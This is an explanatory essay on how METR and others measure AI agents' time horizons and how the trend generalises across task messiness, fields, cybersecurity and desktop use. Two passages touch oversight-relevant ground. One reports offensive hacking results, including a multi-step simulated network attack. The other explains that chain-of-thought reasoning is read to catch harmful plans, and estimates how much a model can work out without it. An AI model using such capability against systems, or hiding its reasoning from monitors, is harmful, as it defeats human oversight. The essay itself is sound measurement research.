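The rise in hazard could also come from differences between tasks. METR never runs the same task at two lengths, so Zhao has to assume that a four-hour task is like a two-hour task that goes on for longer. If four-hour tasks are instead more than twice as hard from the beginning, the data would look the same even if the agent's risk stayed constant while it worked. The proof about the curve is much firmer than the inference that hazard rises, because the proof follows from standard statistical results and doesn't depend on METR's data.

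### Making the same task longer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building longer versions of a task. Wang and colleagues did this for websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured length by the number of actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. They lengthened the database and operating-system tasks by adding steps the agent couldn't skip, and the web and robot tasks by combining several into one.

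They then tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in more than 3,100 runs across over 700 tasks. Success fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. Under a constant hazard, where the chance of failure is the same at each step, success would have fallen by the same proportion each time. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of passing each part would pass 81% of two-part tasks and 73% of three-part tasks. The drop came very early on websites and later for databases and operating systems, so the number of steps an agent can handle in one setting is a poor guide to how many it can handle in another.

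Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by cause, after checking 40 of its verdicts against a human's. Bad plans caused many of the failures, and some types of error appeared mainly in long tasks. In one example, an agent shopping for new goods set the right filter, but after going through many pages it added a "Renewed" item to the basket. The instruction was still in the text available to the model, but the agent no longer followed it. Mistakes like this would make the hazard rise during a task, since there is more to forget as the work goes on.

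The longer tasks also had more sub-goals and conditions, however, so length wasn't the only thing that changed. Both models were much weaker than the best models of 2026, which may handle much longer tasks before their success drops.

Zhao cites three other sets of experiments, by Sinha and colleagues, Hou and colleagues, and Thomas Serval, that score errors step by step or vary the length of one task. To tell the remaining explanations apart, Zhao suggests cutting a long task into pieces that start at the same point but stop at different ones, and running each piece many times. Researchers could also plant mistakes in the agent's earlier work to see whether it recovers or makes more.

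## Are the tasks tidier than real work?

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, so the trend's relevance to general autonomy depends partly on how much worse agents do on messy work and whether that gap closes as they improve.

### The differences METR lists

Kwa and colleagues name five ways their tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, so answers must follow a fixed format, which leaves less room for open-ended choices and value judgements. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource. Few punish a single mistake, partly because such tasks would have required METR to pay for more human attempts. Finally, the setting rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

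The employee who has to win back a lost customer faces the opposite conditions. The customer decides whether the attempt succeeds, and a competitor may make a better offer. The budget is limited, one tactless message could end the conversation, and the customer's needs may change.

Unrealistic tasks are also part of Witkin's case against the chart. METR had already tried to measure how much they matter.

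### Sixteen kinds of mess

Two contractors and a METR researcher labelled each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features that METR thought were common in real work and likely to trouble agents. A task gets one point for each feature, so its messiness score can range from 0 to 16. The features fall roughly into these groups:

| Group | A task gets a point for each of these |
|---|---|
| Goal and scoring | Scoring isn't fully automatic; important details of the scoring are hidden; the result has to serve a purpose that the instructions leave partly unstated; there is no ready-made way to check the answer |
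| Setting | It changes by itself; it is hard to reset; an early mistake could easily do permanent damage; a resource can run out; it is hard to tell which effects the agent caused |
| Others | An opponent exploits weak play; several agents or processes need coordinating in real time |
| Problem | It comes from real life; it has an unusual constraint; the agent has to seek out information |
| The agent itself | It has to modify itself or its tools; it has to make itself better at a wide range of tasks |

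Looking up simple facts on Wikipedia would probably score about 2 under these definitions, because the agent has to seek out information and can't easily check its answer. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The writer has to find an unsolved problem, guess what reviewers will value and judge the results without an answer key. The tasks in METR's set averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8.

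Agents did worse on messier HCAST tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8%, and messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. For example, an agent that passes half of two-hour tasks of average messiness would pass about 31% of two-hour tasks with a messiness score of eight.

METR warns that this may overstate the effect, since it chose the features partly because they seemed to make tasks harder for the models of the time. A small experiment also suggests that making a task messier for people doesn't always make it harder for agents. METR took a task in which the agent searches a set of folders for a fact in a particular report, gave the files meaningless names and stopped telling the agent which report to look in. The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also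 rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. When it wasn't told which report to look in, it searched more widely.

Kwa and colleagues then split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half. Over roughly two years from January 2023, success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves. They found no sign that progress on the messier half was slower or had levelled off.

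### What the messier half can show

This result is the main evidence that growth on tidy tasks carries over to untidy ones, but the messier half was not very messy. The average task scored 3.2, so many tasks in that half probably scored only four or five, and even the messiest scored below the lowest estimate for a research paper. The comparison therefore shows that a little mess did not slow progress much, but it can't show how fast progress is on tasks that score 12.

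TH1 also had only 104 tasks, not counting the SWAA questions, which METR did not score for messiness. Very few of the short tasks were messy. Suppose the cleaner and messier halves each had 20 tasks of under an hour, and newer models' pass rates on them were 40 percentage points higher than older models'. The difference between the two halves' gains would then have a margin of error of about 30 points. If the cleaner half had gained 40 points and the messier half only 20, METR could easily have missed the difference.

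Horizons can also grow by different amounts when success rates rise by the same number of percentage points. Suppose success rose from 50% to 90% on the cleaner half of the tasks and from 20% to 60% on the messier half. Both gains are 40 points, but the log-odds of success rose by 2.2 on the cleaner half and 1.8 on the messier half. For an agent whose log-odds fall by 0.60 with each doubling of task length, the horizon would double 3.7 times on the cleaner half and 3.0 times on the messier half.

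The result is evidence against the claim that agents improve only on perfectly clean tasks. But Kwa and colleagues conclude that the differences between their tasks and real work still cast doubt on whether the rapid gains will generalise.

### Knowing the project already

METR's tasks also require little context, meaning what experienced workers know about a job beyond its instructions. The developer who maintains a software project, for example, may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

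To see how much context matters, METR took five recent issues from one of its own internal projects and split one of them in two. An issue is a request to fix or change something. METR staff had needed this work done, and nobody had selected the issues for being easy to check by program. Contractors without prior knowledge of the project attempted four of the resulting six:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor |
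|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min |
| Half of the issue that METR split | 5 min | 69 min |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min |
| Change a statistical resampling method | 20 min | 113 min |

The contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and even after 113 minutes the last solution needed changes before METR could use it. The contractors lost time finding out what the project's tools were or reminding themselves how a statistical method worked.

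GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 usually knew the tools and methods but had trouble with the larger context of the code. None of them wrote the comments successfully in about 30 attempts. That would be surprising if the job is counted as taking five minutes, but much less so if it is counted as taking 93, because o1 had the longest horizon of the three at about 39 minutes. This supports METR's advice to read the hours as the time a newcomer would need.

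A manager usually needs to know how long a job would take the employee who would otherwise do it. If that employee is five to 18 times faster than a newcomer, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in newcomers' time falls to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours in the employee's time. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon in the employee's time would reach 12 hours in eight to 15 months.

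But dividing by a fixed number may be wrong for longer jobs. Contractors took about 81 minutes on average for the five-minute issues and 113 for the 20-minute one. Newcomers would take these times if they spent about 70 minutes learning the project and then worked at a little under half the maintainer's speed. A task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would then take a maintainer about five hours, instead of the 40 minutes that a fixed ratio gives. The five-hour estimate depends on a single 20-minute issue. An issue that took a maintainer nearly four hours would have been a much better test, but METR has no contractor time for it. Long jobs may also draw on more context than short ones, which would keep the ratio high.

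### Passing the tests without finishing the job

Software developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews and either merges into the project or sends back. Automated tests check whether the program behaves correctly in certain cases, but a maintainer also wants the code to be readable, documented and easy to change.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues came from its trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers, and each took maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue. METR ran tests that the original developers had written and the agent had not seen, and excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

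The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and found that none was fit to merge as it stood, including the four that had passed all the tests.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
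| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Each pull request had at least three of these five problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish those that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and METR calls the estimates very rough.

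The horizon predicted the test results fairly well. On METR's curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should complete about 43% of tasks that take 1.3 hours, close to the observed 38%. But maintainers set that time, and if a newcomer would have needed five times as long, the predicted rate falls to about 13%, or to about 4% at 18 times as long. Prior knowledge therefore probably saved less time here than on METR's internal issues. METR notes that both projects were well documented and that their developers discussed everything in public, so a newcomer could look up much of what the maintainers knew. The maintainers also spent some of their time on documentation and tests, which the automatic score didn't measure.

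The human review is good evidence that an agent can pass the tests without finishing the job, but weak evidence of how often it finishes. If half of all changes that passed the tests were fit to merge, a sample of four would still all be unfit about 6% of the time. Both projects also have stricter standards than much other software, and METR used a basic scaffold with little tailoring.

### Repeating the comparison with newer models

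METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark built from real changes to open-source software. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

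METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some rejections of AI work must reflect differences of opinion or changed standards. METR corrected for this by dividing the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. A model whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time therefore gets a score of 50%.

Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. That is much better than in the earlier study, where none of the 15 changes were acceptable, but the work was also much easier, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. The human versions of the new changes altered about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study, and METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

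Some of the rejected changes were worse than untidy, because they didn't solve the problem or they broke another part of the program. But the newer Claude models improved on qualities that tests don't measure. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, although GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

METR also converted both sets of scores into horizons, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long each task takes people:

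| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is six or seven times shorter when maintainers judge the work than when tests do. From the first model to the last, the horizon doubled between three and four times by tests and twice by maintainers' judgment. This suggests slower growth on the stricter standard, though METR considers the result too noisy to rely on. The benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and the interval for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months longer under maintainers' judgment to two months shorter. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. That difference shrank to 4.1 points,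 with a large margin of error, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release, and it reversed in one of the three projects.

The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because each got a single attempt without feedback, while a human developer can respond to a reviewer's objections. METR suspects that better instructions could fix many of the rejected changes, and does not claim that agents cannot meet the maintainers' standards.

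### A fixed discount or slower growth

Suppose that the tests and the maintainers' judgements are both right about Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that its successors' horizon on tidy tasks doubles every 3.6 months. If messiness is a fixed discount, the horizon on messy tasks grows at the same pace and is always about nine and a half months behind. If messy work depends on a partly different ability, its horizon may grow more slowly. The table shows the result after two years if it grows at half the pace:

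| Standard | At the start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 50 min | 85 h |
| Maintainers, same pace | 8 min | 13.5 h |
| Maintainers, half the pace | 8 min | 81 min |

The first reading fits the similar gains in the messier and cleaner halves of METR's tasks and the steady improvement in code quality. In its 2025 comparison, METR saw agents make decent though incomplete progress on documentation and other work that tests don't cover. These abilities could be improving as fast as other abilities, from a lower starting point.

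The main argument for slower growth is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the result and so may improve test scores faster than judgement. Separately, Naam argues from data on AI use inside companies that horizons on real work are growing more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

The November 2026 task set gives some support to the case for slower growth. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. The researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are for much newer models than those in the pull-request studies, and they make it hard to argue that agents have already overcome the problem. But a score of zero on the designs doesn't show how fast models are improving,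 because nearly useful designs count the same as hopeless ones.

METR argues that the gap is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if language models can learn to judge messy work well enough to replace automatic tests in training. It also considers whether human standards for documentation and readable code will matter less once agents write and maintain most software, but thinks this somewhat unlikely because those qualities seem useful in any large project.

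## Does the doubling appear outside software?

METR's tasks are nearly all software work. If agents are becoming more autonomous in general, their horizons should also be growing in other fields. This could mean that agents have the same horizon in every field, that their horizons grow at the same rate in every field, or only that all of them grow.

METR found that task horizons differ by up to a hundredfold between fields. Growth rates differ less, although driving has improved much more slowly than mathematics. Horizons grew in every field METR could measure, but it could measure only fields that already had a suitable benchmark.

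### Horizons from published scores

The main comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR mostly reused other people's results, choosing nine benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and at least some information about how long the tasks take people.

Most benchmarks publish only one overall percentage for each model, which isn't enough to determine both unknowns in METR's curve, the horizon and the slope. Where a benchmark reported results by task or by level of difficulty, METR estimated both. Otherwise it assumed that the log-odds of success fall by 0.60 with each doubling of task length, which is about the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score.

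Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 5-, 20- and 80-minute tasks. An agent that scores 50% has a horizon of 20 minutes whatever the slope, because the short and long tasks balance out. For an agent that scores 70%, a slope of 0.60 gives a horizon of 66 minutes, but the true horizon would be 49 minutes if the slope were 1.2, and 2.6 hours if it were 0.3. The method is therefore much less reliable for very high or very low scores. When METR tried it on its own tasks, the results were usually within 25% of the original horizons and always within a factor of two.

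METR also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. On three benchmarks, it divided the human times by the share of people who succeeded. For example, people completed 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer, so METR counted each task as taking people 38% longer. It didn't make this adjustment for its own tasks, which may make software horizons look slightly short by comparison.

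The human times are rougher estimates than those for METR's own tasks. For programming contests, Thomas Kwa of METR used about 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, the times he had needed when practising for job interviews. For one mathematics benchmark, he timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right.

### Similar growth from very different levels

These were the results for the best models in 2025:

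| Domain | Benchmarks | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200 minutes or more; about 100 on METR's tasks | 2–6 months; about 4 on METR's tasks |
| Mathematics contests | MATH, Mock AIME | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months; about 3 on Mock AIME |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
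| Visual computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter, or about 1 to 2.5 minutes | Similar to the fields above |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | Closer to software than to computer use | About 20 months |
| Video | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | – |

Time horizons on METR's software tasks grew at a rate near the middle of the task sets compared, so fast growth was not limited to those tasks. But agents that could do software tasks that take people well over an hour struggled with computer-use tasks that take people a few minutes.

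The 50-fold gap in computer use amounts to a delay of about two years, since it equals 5.6 doublings at four months each.

How much we can infer about autonomy from this gap depends on its cause. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it examined, often after the agent had planned the right steps. Better vision and clicking might therefore close much of the gap without any improvement in planning. METR doubts that problems with vision and clicking explain the whole gap, because agents also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure as text.

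Much larger gaps between fields are possible. METR cites a remark by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs plausibly have horizons of years. Computers could beat the best human players at chess in 1997, but not at Go until 2016. A long horizon in one field therefore doesn't guarantee one in a similar field, although today's general models may transfer their skills better than those programs, which were each built for one game.

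Driving is the main evidence against a common growth rate. METR counted an hour of driving without a driver takeover as success on a one-hour task. If a takeover is equally likely in every minute, the 50% horizon is ln 2 (about 0.69) times the average time between takeovers, so an average of 100 minutes gives a horizon of 69 minutes. The driving horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, it grows 2.3-fold in two years, while a horizon that doubles every three months grows 256-fold.

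The driving data come from a website that combines surveys with readings from tracking apps, and drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well. METR also thinks Waymo, a rival company, is probably far ahead of Tesla. The 20-month doubling time is therefore for one company's product and may not apply to the best self-driving systems.

All these levels are from 2025, and the software figure is badly out of date. Lee gives Claude Opus 4.6 a software horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and later models have completed software tasks that take people about a working week. On GPQA Diamond, the best models now score about 95%, which leaves too few failures to measure a horizon. If the computer-use horizon had kept doubling every four months from March 2025, it would have reached 30 to 80 minutes by November 2026, but this is only a projection.

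METR concluded that even in fields where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. That forecast depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting level. In five years, a two-minute horizon grows to more than 1,000 hours if it doubles every four months, but to only 16 minutes if it doubles every 20 months.

### Why video tasks have no useful horizon

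METR left video out of its main comparison because longer videos were not much harder for the models. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours), which is far longer than any video in the benchmark.

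A video's length is a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer a question about it, since a person can skip to the relevant scene. To check whether irrelevant footage was obscuring a stronger relationship between length and success, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed to answer the question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were also consistent with no effect.

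METR suspects that answering questions about longer videos doesn't require more steps. Someone who wants to know the colour of a character's coat needs to find one clear shot of it, whether the film lasts ten minutes or two hours. A longer software task usually involves more decisions, and the agent can go wrong at each of them.

A task's price, like its length, can fail to predict whether a model succeeds. METR found no significant relationship between price and o1's success on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. This surprised METR, because the work seems similar to its own tasks.

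A horizon can still be calculated in these cases, but it means much less. On METR's curve, where *b* is the fall in log-odds per doubling of task length:

doublings of the horizon = gain in log-odds / *b*

With *b* at 0.60, an agent's success rate on tasks at its old horizon has to rise from 50% to 65% for the horizon to double. Gemini 1.5 Pro's results on video imply a *b* of about 0.14, so a rise from 50% to 53.5% is enough. A lower *b* means a flatter curve, on which a small improvement lengthens the horizon more. METR therefore excluded benchmarks on which *b* was below 0.25 for more than half the models, and suggests that a plain percentage score may be more informative for those benchmarks.

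Nguyen and Fithian say a jump in horizon is misleading when one AI system has a much longer horizon than another but is only slightly more likely to succeed on tasks as long as either horizon. The difference in ability is then small. They add that a single scale of difficulty may still work well in a field where this happens, even though human time is the wrong way to label it.

### Text tasks from across the economy

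Human time also predicted success poorly in a much larger study of ordinary work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested 41 language models on 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do. The tasks cover 22 job families, including law, management, sales and healthcare.

The researchers collected one or two written examples of each task and had five of the models respond to each example. People with experience of the work rated the responses from 1 to 9 from a manager's point of view. A score of 7 or more meant the response was usable without edits. The raters also reported how long the task takes people, which was mostly between one and ten hours.

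Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60% of the responses were usable without changes. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human lowered the log-odds of a usable response by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to 53%. When Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the relationship on METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, which would reduce 60% to 34%. The curves for single agents on METR's tasks are steeper still, with a fall of about 2, probably because fitting one curve to strong and weak models together flattens it.

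The relationship also varied between job families. In 11 of the 22, success fell detectably with task length, by 0.14 to 0.39 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in length. In the other 11, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for why their results differ from METR's. METR's set includes tasks that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones changed its slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the reported times can also flatten a curve, but the times would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The researchers think a more important reason is that METR's tasks tend to have definite answers, while theirs are more open-ended and draw on a wider mix of knowledge.

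The subject of the work seems to matter less than the format of the test may, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was 0.29, almost the same as for all jobs together. The prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the model had to answer in no more than 700 words. It couldn't open files, use software or ask anyone a question. If a person spends most of a 20-hour report finding documents and talking to colleagues, the test removed much of what makes the task long. The study is therefore good evidence about the quality of written answers in many occupations, but weak evidence about whether an agent can keep working towards a goal.

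Progress was still fast. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models produced usable responses to 60% of tasks that take people about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70%. Over that period, success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and by similar amounts on short and long tasks.

The same progress looks much faster when expressed as a horizon. Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's. Over 15 months, that would lengthen the tasks that models complete 60% of the time from an hour and a half to about 70 hours. If success rates fell with task length as steeply as they do for a typical METR agent, such growth would raise the success rate on the original 90-minute tasks from 60% to 98%, but in this study it rose by about ten points. The researchers warn that when success rates barely fall as tasks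 get longer, the doubling time can be very short with almost no additional automation, and prefer to report the change in success rates.

The two kinds of curve would also affect workers differently. With a steep curve, AI may quickly go from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. They instead found a rising tide, in which models slowly become more reliable at tasks of every length. Even by late 2025, the models' 80% horizon on these tasks was at most about five minutes.

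### Cybersecurity

Agents' horizons in cybersecurity have grown at about the same pace as in software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives agents self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures horizons at an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

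In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had reduced the estimate to 4.7 months for models since late 2024. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons over roughly the same period.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than this trend predicted, but AISI can't say by how much. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. Experts also estimated the human times for nearly two thirds of AISI's tasks, so the levels share some of the weaknesses of METR's.

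Mythos Preview could also carry out longer attacks. In six of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and in three of ten it completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. AISI gave the agents initial access to both networks, and neither had active defences, so a real attack would be harder.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity and tested ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the doubling time was 9.8 months measured since 2019 and 5.7 months measured since 2024. With a limit of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on software is four times as long, and the lower bound of its confidence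 interval is five hours. The token limit and the choice of experts may account for some of the difference.

These results are independent evidence for the pace of growth, but they extend it only to hacking, which is similar to software work. Hackers work mostly at a command line, read and write code, and can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, so agents that improve at METR's tasks should improve at hacking too.

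### Answers without written reasoning

A model's horizon also depends on whether it is allowed to write out its reasoning before it answers, as current models usually do. Researchers can read this reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), to check for harmful plans, so they want to know how much a model can work out without it.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, reports a test of GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks of mathematics, puzzles, language, coding and other skills. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. The post puts its 50% horizon under these conditions at probably 15 to 40 minutes. When Astra can write out its reasoning and use tools, it can finish software tasks that take people about a working week, which is 60 to 160 times as long. This ratio is only a rough guide because the tasks differ as well as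 the conditions.

*Think Fast*, an earlier study that used the same tasks, estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at three minutes. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons without written reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the new estimate is right, Astra reached roughly the level forecast for 2030 in 2026.

But the estimate depends heavily on an assumption about tasks that Astra was not given. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the tests contained too few failures to determine where its success rate falls to 50%. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted horizon was two and a half hours, but the confidence interval extended far beyond the longest tasks. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of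 them. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. When they instead added three, with tasks of four, eight and 16 hours, the estimate was 43 minutes.

The assumption is plausible because Astra already failed most of a set of much shorter puzzles. But a critic on the forum pointed out that the fitted curve doesn't predict it, so the assumption has to rest on other evidence.

Astra's horizons on the separate benchmarks ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage in an agent's actions. The median was two to three minutes, no longer than GPT-5.5's overall horizon, but it probably understates the progress because it leaves out the benchmarks that Astra had mastered. Astra scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and 19.5 percentage points higher on average. These scores show that its ability without written reasoning had clearly grown,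 but the tests can't establish a doubling time.

### Which fields have benchmarks

METR could include only fields that already had a benchmark, published scores for many models and some indication of how long the tasks take people. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work for long periods, notes that only a few benchmarks report human times directly. Researchers who want to compare horizons across more fields therefore need to time people as well as write more tasks.

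Relying mostly on benchmarks probably makes growth look faster than it is across all work. People tend to build benchmarks that are cheap to run and score, and developers can easily use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. METR also thinks people may choose fields where they expect progress soon, since a benchmark on which every model scores zero for years isn't much use. The driving data, which didn't come from a benchmark, showed by far the slowest growth. That is consistent with this bias, though one example can't establish a pattern.

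METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that its benchmarks mostly leave out the skills they need. Mertens and colleagues partly fill this gap. In their tests, models produced usable responses to 56% of management tasks and 65% of tasks for healthcare practitioners and technicians. But the researchers first used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which a language model would cut the time needed by less than 10%. The remaining tasks involved substantial writing, such as drafting a plan, rather than persuading a reluctant colleague or examining a patient.

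There is also little evidence on whether fields that start far behind catch up, keep their distance or stall. Computer use was the only field with a very short horizon in METR's comparison, and METR couldn't estimate the slope of its curve from OSWorld's scores. METR expects the date when agents can automate AI research, or the wider economy, to depend on the skills that improve last. Those are probably the skills that existing benchmarks are least likely to cover.

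## Why do agents still fail some tasks that take people minutes?

In 2025, the best agents had a software horizon of about an hour, yet people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less than an hour. Epoch AI examined this puzzle in its essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* The puzzle is greater now that agents can finish software tasks that take people about a working week.

### Why nobody has automated email

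The essay gives three main reasons. Horizons differ enormously between fields, and only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy are remote work. Many jobs also need success rates of 95% or more, and horizons are much shorter at those rates. Real tasks are also tied to other tasks and to knowledge that nobody has written down.

The last reason best explains why agents still fail at some email tasks. Language models write fluent messages faster than any person. But to answer a message about a possible job, a model would need to be told whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a project, it would need a record of what two people said in a meeting. Giving a model someone's calendar is easy, but giving it their conversations would mean recording much of their day.

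The puzzle also depends partly on whose time is used. METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, who lack this kind of knowledge. A stranger answering someone else's email might need most of a morning to find out what to say. Many emails that take their recipient ten minutes are therefore much longer tasks by METR's definition.

Some people may underuse AI, but Epoch AI doubts this is the main explanation. It cites a survey in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said the tools were not helpful, required or used in their work, and only 14% said they didn't understand them.

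Epoch AI concludes that nobody should read METR's result as "AI can do most things people do in an hour", and that the time horizon's doubling time matters more than its absolute length. Missing context can't fully explain these failures, because agents have also failed short tasks that came with everything they needed.

### Two minutes at a desktop

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* tests agents on small jobs on a Linux desktop, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. The median task takes a person just under two minutes. In April 2024, the best model completed 12% of the tasks, compared with 72% for people.

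The best score was just over 40% when Epoch AI predicted in its essay that scores would exceed 85% by the end of 2025. Scores rose quickly but missed that date. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table.

GPT-4 had a software time horizon of about four minutes in March 2023. Based on task length alone, METR's curve predicts that it would pass more than half of two-minute tasks, but agents took over two more years to pass half of OSWorld.

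The scores also overstate how well agents handle a desktop. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a command line, and that agents can do much of another 30% with short scripts instead of a mouse. It also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. XLANG Lab rewrote most of the instructions in July 2025, so later scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones or with the 72% for people. Some tasks mainly test whether the agent guesses what the user meant. For example, an instruction to "align" a text box to the right could mean moving the box or moving the words inside it.

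*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) introduced a much harder set of 108 tasks, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of them. Its average score with partial credit was higher, at 54.8%, because agents often got most of a task right but missed a detail.

The shorter tasks were hard too. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. On METR's curve, with the slope of 0.60 used earlier, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would pass about 92% of 45-minute tasks. Of the tasks under 30 minutes, 44% were hard for agents, meaning five models averaged a partial score below 30%. Based on the published percentages, this group probably had only about nine tasks, so the 44% may be four of them. The result for tasks under 45 minutes is probably more reliable, but both results support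 *OSWorld 2.0*'s conclusion that software horizons transfer only partly to general computer use.

Newer models have improved on these results. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% full completion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says the model scored 72.6%, but this shouldn't be compared with the full-completion figures.

### Games without instructions

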